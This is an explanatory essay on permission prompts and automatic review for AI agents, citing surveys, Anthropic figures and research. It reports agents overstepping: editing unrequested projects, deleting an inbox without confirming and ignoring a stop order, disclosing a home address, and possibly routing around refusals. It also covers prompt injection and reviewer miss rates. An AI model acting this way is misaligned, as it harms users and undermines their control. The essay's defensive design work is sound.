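People who use coding agents at work may see these prompts all day. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), then surveyed 115 others. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions, and they could choose more than one description of how they handled requests.

| Statement | Share of 107 respondents |
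|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Refuses blanket permission and prefers to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| Checks requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

These answers are self-reported, and they depend on the question. In the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions in general, while 47.7% said they read requests carefully. The researchers suspect that more than a third have really become less careful. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online forums, so people with strong opinions about permissions were probably more likely to take part.

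Respondents did distinguish sensibly between requests. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to approve an action that only reads data, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear limits. Two-thirds were less willing when a request didn't fit the task, much as phone users refuse requests they don't expect. 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

But a permission that fits the task can still let an agent do more than the user asked. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the interviewee hadn't requested.

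Refusals can be just as ambiguous. Another interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent stopped asking and tried a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Someone who clicks "Deny" when an agent asks to read a password file may object to the agent reading that one file or may not want it to use their password at all, but the button records the same answer either way.

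### When repeated approval is not a preference

"Allow" is also ambiguous. Like the classifiers on phones, an agent's software can't distinguish a developer who approves 40 similar commands because they seem safe from one who has stopped reading them because of a deadline in an hour.

The interviews suggest that people approve requests both because they come to trust an agent and because they stop paying attention. One developer became more willing to approve requests after good experiences with particular agents. Another noticed that the requests were all similar and said, "So after that, I stopped caring". A third often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval alone shouldn't count as evidence that someone wants the system to make the same decision for them in the future.

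The distinction matters because software could easily turn a pattern of approvals into a standing grant. If the developer approved out of fatigue, that grant would remove the small chance they still had of noticing a bad command in a prompt. Showing them the proposed rule and asking about it directly would be safer, preferably not in the middle of a task. Yan similarly suggests that the system spot repeated approvals of messages to one recipient and offer a rule for that recipient alone.

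### What a 93% approval rate can and can't show

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which cites the figure in describing how people stop paying close attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the rate had reached 97% by August 2026.

Like denial rates on phones, these figures are a poor measure of how well people decide. Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 requests, and a sensible person would refuse 20 of them. Someone who reads every request and decides perfectly approves 98%. Someone who refuses 7% at random without reading them has a lower approval rate, 93%, but much worse judgment, because they catch only one or two of the 20 bad requests.

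Bad requests may well be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took on its public API were irreversible, though one of Anthropic's own models classified the actions. When an edit is easy to undo, approving it quickly and checking the result later may be reasonable. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom deliberately checked less when little was at stake.

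People can also supervise an agent without refusing its requests. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but an agent that runs unchecked may also give people more reasons to interrupt.

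The same users who refuse 3% of individual requests reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. So they are willing to say no to the agent, at least when it asks about the whole task. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and rejecting one may just mean asking for changes.

To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers have to include requests that people clearly should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to an obviously dangerous command, and 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

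That decline looks like habituation, but most of the failure must have another cause, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They may have cared less than they would about their own projects, or they may have wanted to finish a paid task. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making automatic review the default. Its automatic system blocked 89% of the same commands. Despite these limitations, the test is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate.

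Another possible cause is that people can't tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, people had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the file contains. Reports of accidents can't show how often people approve such commands safely, but they show that reading a prompt carefully isn't always enough.

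Yan's participants saw descriptions such as "Read your private messages" instead of commands, and those who decided on every action refused about 60% of the overreaching actions. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but clear wording probably contributed to that refusal rate.

People can also do well when they watch an agent at work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment with agents that operate websites on a person's behalf. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for manipulative designs when supervising an agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

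### Predicting what a person would allow

If people can't give every request enough attention, software could learn from their earlier answers and decide some requests for them, as researchers have tried on phones. This is harder for agents because they can request many more kinds of data than phone apps can. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a permission assistant for this purpose in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*.

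The researchers first asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about tasks such as booking travel or retrieving tax records. For each piece of data the assistant wanted to share with a tool, participants could choose to share it always, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. In a quarter of the questions, the researchers added data that the task didn't require.

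People chose "always" for 34% of the requests and "never" for 11%, on average. "Always" was most common for entertainment (56%) and least common for finance (22%). People settled requests in advance far more often than in Yan's study, where fewer than one rule in five settled anything in advance. People may find it easier to decide about a particular piece of data and a particular tool than about a whole category of actions.

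The permission assistant then predicted each person's answers as follows:

1. A language model received a short profile of the person, including their age range, education, use of AI and attitude to privacy.
2. It also received the person's earlier decisions, each with the task, the data, the tool and the answer.
3. A second program looked for people who had given similar answers and used their decisions to predict the missing ones. Online shops recommend products in much the same way.
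4. The language model received the second program's most confident predictions as additional examples.
5. It then predicted whether the person would allow a new request and stated how confident it was.

Suppose someone has always refused to share their Social Security number with a banking tool, and people who gave similar answers also withhold it from a tax tool. If the tax tool requests this person's number, the assistant would probably refuse, even though the person has never answered that question.

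The predictions were correct 85.1% of the time. A version that acted only when the model was very confident was correct 94.4% of the time, but it decided only about a quarter of the requests.

| | Decides every request | Decides only when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of its decisions | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| Requests decided, out of 100 | 100 | 26 |
| Wrong decisions, out of 100 requests | About 15 | 1 or 2 |
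| Requests left to the person, out of 100 | 0 | 74 |

The confident version is clearly safer, but the person would still have to answer three-quarters of the prompts, so supervising an agent would be only somewhat less tiresome.

The 85.1% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a program that approved everything in the test would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of a person's earlier decisions, the assistant was right only 66.9% of the time, although it correctly predicted most of the refusals. With one to four earlier answers, its accuracy rose to 77.7%. Even with the full history, it would have shared about 15% of the data that people never wanted to share.

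A more serious limitation is that the test included only "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the temporary answers people gave to more than half of the requests. The reported accuracy therefore applies only to decisions people were ready to make permanent. When people gave a temporary answer, they were asking the assistant to check with them next time, so guessing, even correctly, would have gone against their wishes.

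Accuracy also varied greatly with the data. The assistant was right every time about hobbies and interests, but only 59% of the time about payment details, where it wrongly refused most of the requests that people would have allowed. Such refusals could stop an agent from completing tasks like booking a flight. Accuracy varied just as much between people. Every prediction was correct for about one person in eight, but only 49% were correct for someone who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

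Finally, participants often shared data that the task didn't require. They shared such data 78% of the time when they mistakenly believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time when they recognized that it wasn't. An assistant that learned from these answers would repeat their mistakes, like the classifiers on phones. People may overshare even more in daily use, because Wu and colleagues had asked participants about their privacy concerns beforehand and warned them that the agent might request too much.

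## Which lessons from phones and browsers fail for AI agents?

Permission prompts on phones depend on three assumptions about apps. An app runs code that its developer wrote in advance, it can request only permissions the platform has listed, and its user is usually holding the phone when it asks. An AI agent may break all three assumptions, so the same prompts won't necessarily work as well for agents.

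### Nobody can list the actions in advance

Android 11 had 31 permissions that required a prompt. Yan collected 538 tools from just 36 of the servers that supply tools to agents, and an agent can discover more during a task.

Wu and colleagues argue that install-time permission lists don't suit most agent tasks, because an agent often learns which data it needs only after it starts. An agent booking a hotel might find out from the hotel's website that it needs a passport number. Runtime prompts suit apps that use a few resources, but they would constantly interrupt an agent that needs many.

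One solution is to write rules about consequences instead of tools. A rule about spending money can apply to a shopping tool that didn't exist when the person wrote it. But something has to work out what each new tool does. Yan used a language model for this and tested it on 100 unfamiliar tools, including some deliberately difficult ones. Its labels matched those of human reviewers 90% of the time for a tool's main action, but only 69% of the time for its full set of actions. If a tool moves files to another service and the model labels this as sending but misses that the tool deletes the originals, a rule against deletion won't apply.

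An agent can also look for a plan that needs less access. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent preparing a report can process the records locally or send them to an outside service. If both methods produce a good enough report, the agent should prefer a plan that needs only the permissions it already has, and ask for more only if it finds no such plan. An agent can make this choice for each task, whereas an app's developer makes it once for all users.

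### The same permission can be harmless or harmful

A phone permission usually names a resource, such as contacts. This is too coarse for an agent, because the harm may depend on the exact recipient, amount or file. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) point out in *Context is Key for Agent Security* that deleting an email may be right or wrong depending on its content, the user's goals and the available storage.

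In September 2026, Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to the house, according to a Guardian headline that Michael and Roesner cite. Sellers often give buyers their address, so "always share" and "never share" would both be poor rules. *Capable but Careless* (2026) describes a test of this problem, in which an agent succeeds only if it shares some information and withholds the rest.

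Tsai and Bagdasarian propose a system that writes new rules for each task, in a form that a person can check. For "delete last year's newsletters", the rules might allow the agent to delete only messages from mailing lists, and only from that year. These rules are much narrower than "Always allow deletion", and the person doesn't have to write them. But the system can still misinterpret a vague request.

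An agent also needs to know the preferences of the person it works for. Michael and Roesner consider a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule would frustrate someone who uses a small travel agency, and it would be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share their passport details. Google's 2026 report *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, whose authors include Nissenbaum, argues that agents should comply with society's norms and expectations. Its abstract, on Lillian Tsai's Google Research staff page, describes building such agents as a set of open research problems. But an agent that knows only what most people would accept can't tell which of these two travelers it is working for.

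### An agent acts in its user's name

An app is a third party, and people can often deny it a permission without losing much, but an agent is more like an assistant, who can do little without access. In a newsletter about agents and privacy, Leathern writes that an agent buying a concert ticket might need to read browser cookies, unlock the password manager, search emails for confirmation codes and edit the calendar. Leathern quotes Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, who calls this "root-like permission", meaning something close to full control of the device.

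Such wide access takes away a clue that phone users rely on. Bonné and colleagues found that users most often refused a request because they thought the app shouldn't need the permission. A flashlight app that requests contacts looks suspicious, but a general-purpose agent could plausibly need almost any permission.

Mistakes and attacks can also do more damage, because other people may mistake the agent's messages for the user's. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI risks, warns that someone who takes over an agent with access to email, files and financial services can impersonate its user.

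However, an agent that needs an account doesn't need everything the account allows. Muse lets people grant permission to read email but not to send it, according to PPC Land. Zhou and Zhang also describe systems in which a separate program holds the credentials and carries out only the operation the user approved. In the concert example, that program could log in to the ticket site without showing the agent any passwords.

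### What an agent reads can change what it does

Someone who has used a weather app for a year has reasonable evidence of how it will behave tomorrow, unless the developer changes it. The same isn't true of agents, because they take instructions in ordinary language and also read emails and web pages written in it. An attacker can hide instructions in a page and hope that the agent follows them, which is called prompt injection. The Future of Life Institute notes that this can change an agent's behavior without any change to its code.

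An agent that has handled 50 tasks well using its owner's files may still be unsafe on the next task, when it reads a stranger's website. Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues were less willing to grant permissions when the agent had made mistakes. This is sensible, but a record without mistakes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems if all the tasks were alike.

Telling an agent to be careful isn't enough. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when told to.

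A better defense is to limit what each source of text can determine. Suppose a person has approved sending a report to their contact at a partner company. Zhou and Zhang would let the agent use a trusted directory to identify this contact as Alice, because that only fills in a detail of the existing approval. An instruction in a document to copy in Bob would add a recipient, which the document has no authority to do.

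Models are also getting better at ignoring planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models when they used auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions. Without that review, 0.09% succeeded on average, so most of the protection came from the models. But the testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks designed for the newer ones might work better.

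### Harmless grants can combine

An agent with permission to read private files and send messages could email someone's tax return to a stranger, even if both permission prompts were accurate and the person answered them sensibly. Each permission can seem reasonable on its own, because reading private files does little harm if the agent can't send anything, and sending messages is fairly safe if it has nothing private to reveal.

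Combined permissions are a simpler problem on phones. Any Android app that can read a location can also send it, but an app combines its permissions only in ways its developer programmed, while an agent can find new combinations as it works. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs of tools (20 × 19 ÷ 2), far too many to ask the user about one by one.

Instead of examining every pair, a system can keep track of the data:

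1. The agent opens a tax return, and the system labels the contents private.
2. The agent writes a summary, which inherits the label.
3. The agent tries to email the summary. The system checks whether the person has approved this recipient for private data, and if not, it blocks the message or asks.

Muse does something similar with outgoing data. According to SiliconANGLE, a monitor called Sentinel checks everything that leaves the user's virtual machine (the isolated computer where the agent works) against existing policies.

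The drawback of labels is that they spread. If one private file's label carries over to everything the agent writes afterwards, even a harmless message may need approval, and the person must again answer constant prompts. Handling the tax return in an isolated session would limit this.

### The agent may explain its own request

App developers write their rationales and pre-prompts in advance, so an app store can check the text before users see it. An agent can write a new explanation for each request and adapt it to the conversation, so nobody has reviewed it before the user reads it. The explanation may be persuasive even if the agent is honestly mistaken.

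In Anthropic's auto mode, an automatic reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the reviewer because the agent might use them to convince it that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. The reviewer performed worse on a test of overreach when Anthropic also showed it the agent's messages and tool results.

People who approve requests by hand usually see the agent's explanations. Hiding these completely would be a mistake, because a person may need to know why a travel-booking agent suddenly wants a passport number. But ordinary software should state the facts, such as the recipient, the amount and whether the person can undo the action. The agent's reason could then appear separately, labeled as written by the agent.

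### The person may be away

When a phone app asks for the microphone, the user is usually paying attention, but agents can work for hours without supervision. Anthropic reports that the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight. A permission prompt at 2 a.m. may delay the work until morning.

Refusing whenever nobody answers can also harm the user. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) considers an agent renting an apartment for someone. The rental agency's agent demands biometric identification and a full bank history, so the user's security software cancels the transaction. The demand is unreasonable and the refusal protects the data, but the user loses the money they have already spent. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy.

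The software could instead pause at the last point where the person can still choose, if the other side will wait. It could also ask about likely problems before the person leaves. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, recommend looking for ambiguities while the person is still describing the task. This won't reveal every problem in advance, but someone renting an apartment could at least say which documents they are willing to share.

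### Should software approve requests for the person?

Wu and colleagues call automated permission decisions "a necessity" for agents, because agents use more data than people can reasonably be asked to judge. Michael and Roesner worry more about users losing control. They criticize companies for making users choose between constant prompts and a model that reviews actions with little transparency, and they want products to disclose when and how a model makes these decisions.

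Roesner co-wrote both papers, and their positions overlap. Wu and colleagues also want people to be able to make explicit decisions, revoke permissions and correct the assistant. Michael and Roesner also want fewer prompts, but would prefer fixed rules that always give the same answer. They disagree mainly about how far to trust a model with cases that no rule covers.

Wang and colleagues make a broader case for keeping people involved. They argue that a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out information that even a perfect model can't supply, such as how much risk the person will accept. This is true, but it only shows that the person has to provide that information at some point. It doesn't show that they should answer every prompt, and someone who taps "Allow" without reading provides no information.

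They also warn that an attacker who can fool an agent may be able to fool the model that reviews it. Anthropic reduces this risk by not showing the reviewer the web pages and files that the agent reads.

Their evidence from industry went out of date quickly. In April 2026, they found that none of 21 commercial and open-source systems used a model to check actions against the user's intent, while 15 asked for approval at runtime. In August, Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud's platform for business agents now also checks tool calls against the user's intent, using a design by Tsai and Bagdasarian.

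A reviewer that interrupts less often also misses more. Anthropic's reviewer first runs a fast check that flags anything suspicious, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever was flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the second check reduces mistaken blocks from about 850 to 40. It also makes the system miss more than twice as much overreach, although the test for this was small.

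Whether automatic review is good enough depends on what it replaces. In June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that let it run practically any command, according to Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Automatic review is clearly an improvement for these users. Anthropic admits that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

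Permissions probably work best when software decides routine actions that people can undo, and asks the person about the limits of the task and anything irreversible. People also need to see which decisions the software made. OpenAI's Codex has a visible switch for automatic review, which was off by default when Michael and Roesner tested it. But the switch applied to every tool in a session, so people couldn't use automatic review for editing files while approving emails themselves.

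### Lessons that still apply

**Asking in context.** Phone users are warier of permission requests that seem out of place, and so are developers who work with agents. But just before a tool call may no longer be the best time to ask, because the person may be doing something else. Asking at the start of the task is often better, and Claude Code users seem more willing to reject a plan than a single request.

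Limiting the harm from a wrong answer is the lesson that transfers best, because it works even if the person isn't paying attention or the reviewer makes a mistake. Agents also offer more ways to apply it. For example, an agent can save an email as a draft instead of sending it. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), people can limit Muse's permissions to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

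**Selection can express approval.** Someone who picks three files for an agent to summarize has already decided what it may read. This works less well when the agent has to find the files, since a person can't select a receipt they want it to find among 10,000 emails. The agent could search a copy of the mailbox in an isolated session and propose a selection for the person to edit. But people may accept a proposed list without checking it, so their acceptance is weaker evidence of approval than a list they made themselves.

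**Penalizing permission requests could backfire with AI agents.** Browsers could penalize websites by hiding their notification prompts, since a website that can't ask doesn't get the permission. But an agent that doesn't get approval may look for another way to do the task, so penalizing it for asking could teach it not to ask. It is safer to penalize plans that need unnecessary access and to limit repeated attempts. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and it stops if nobody is there to ask.

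**Revocation should be easy.** People need this even more with agents, because each "Always allow" adds to what an agent can do without asking. Wang and colleagues found that only two of the 21 systems supported any way of narrowing an agent's permissions. That count seems too low, since people can remove saved rules in Claude Code, but the paper is right that most permissions only grow. Android's automatic reset, which removes permissions from apps that people have stopped using, would be worth copying. But an agent's software should track when it last used each rule, not just when the person last used the agent, because someone may use an agent every day and never again need a rule that lets it delete files.

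Revoking an agent's permission, even immediately, can't recall a message that has arrived or reliably stop a request that another service is already processing. A stop button should therefore also show what the agent has done and which requests are pending, so that the person can, for example, call a hotel before it charges their card.
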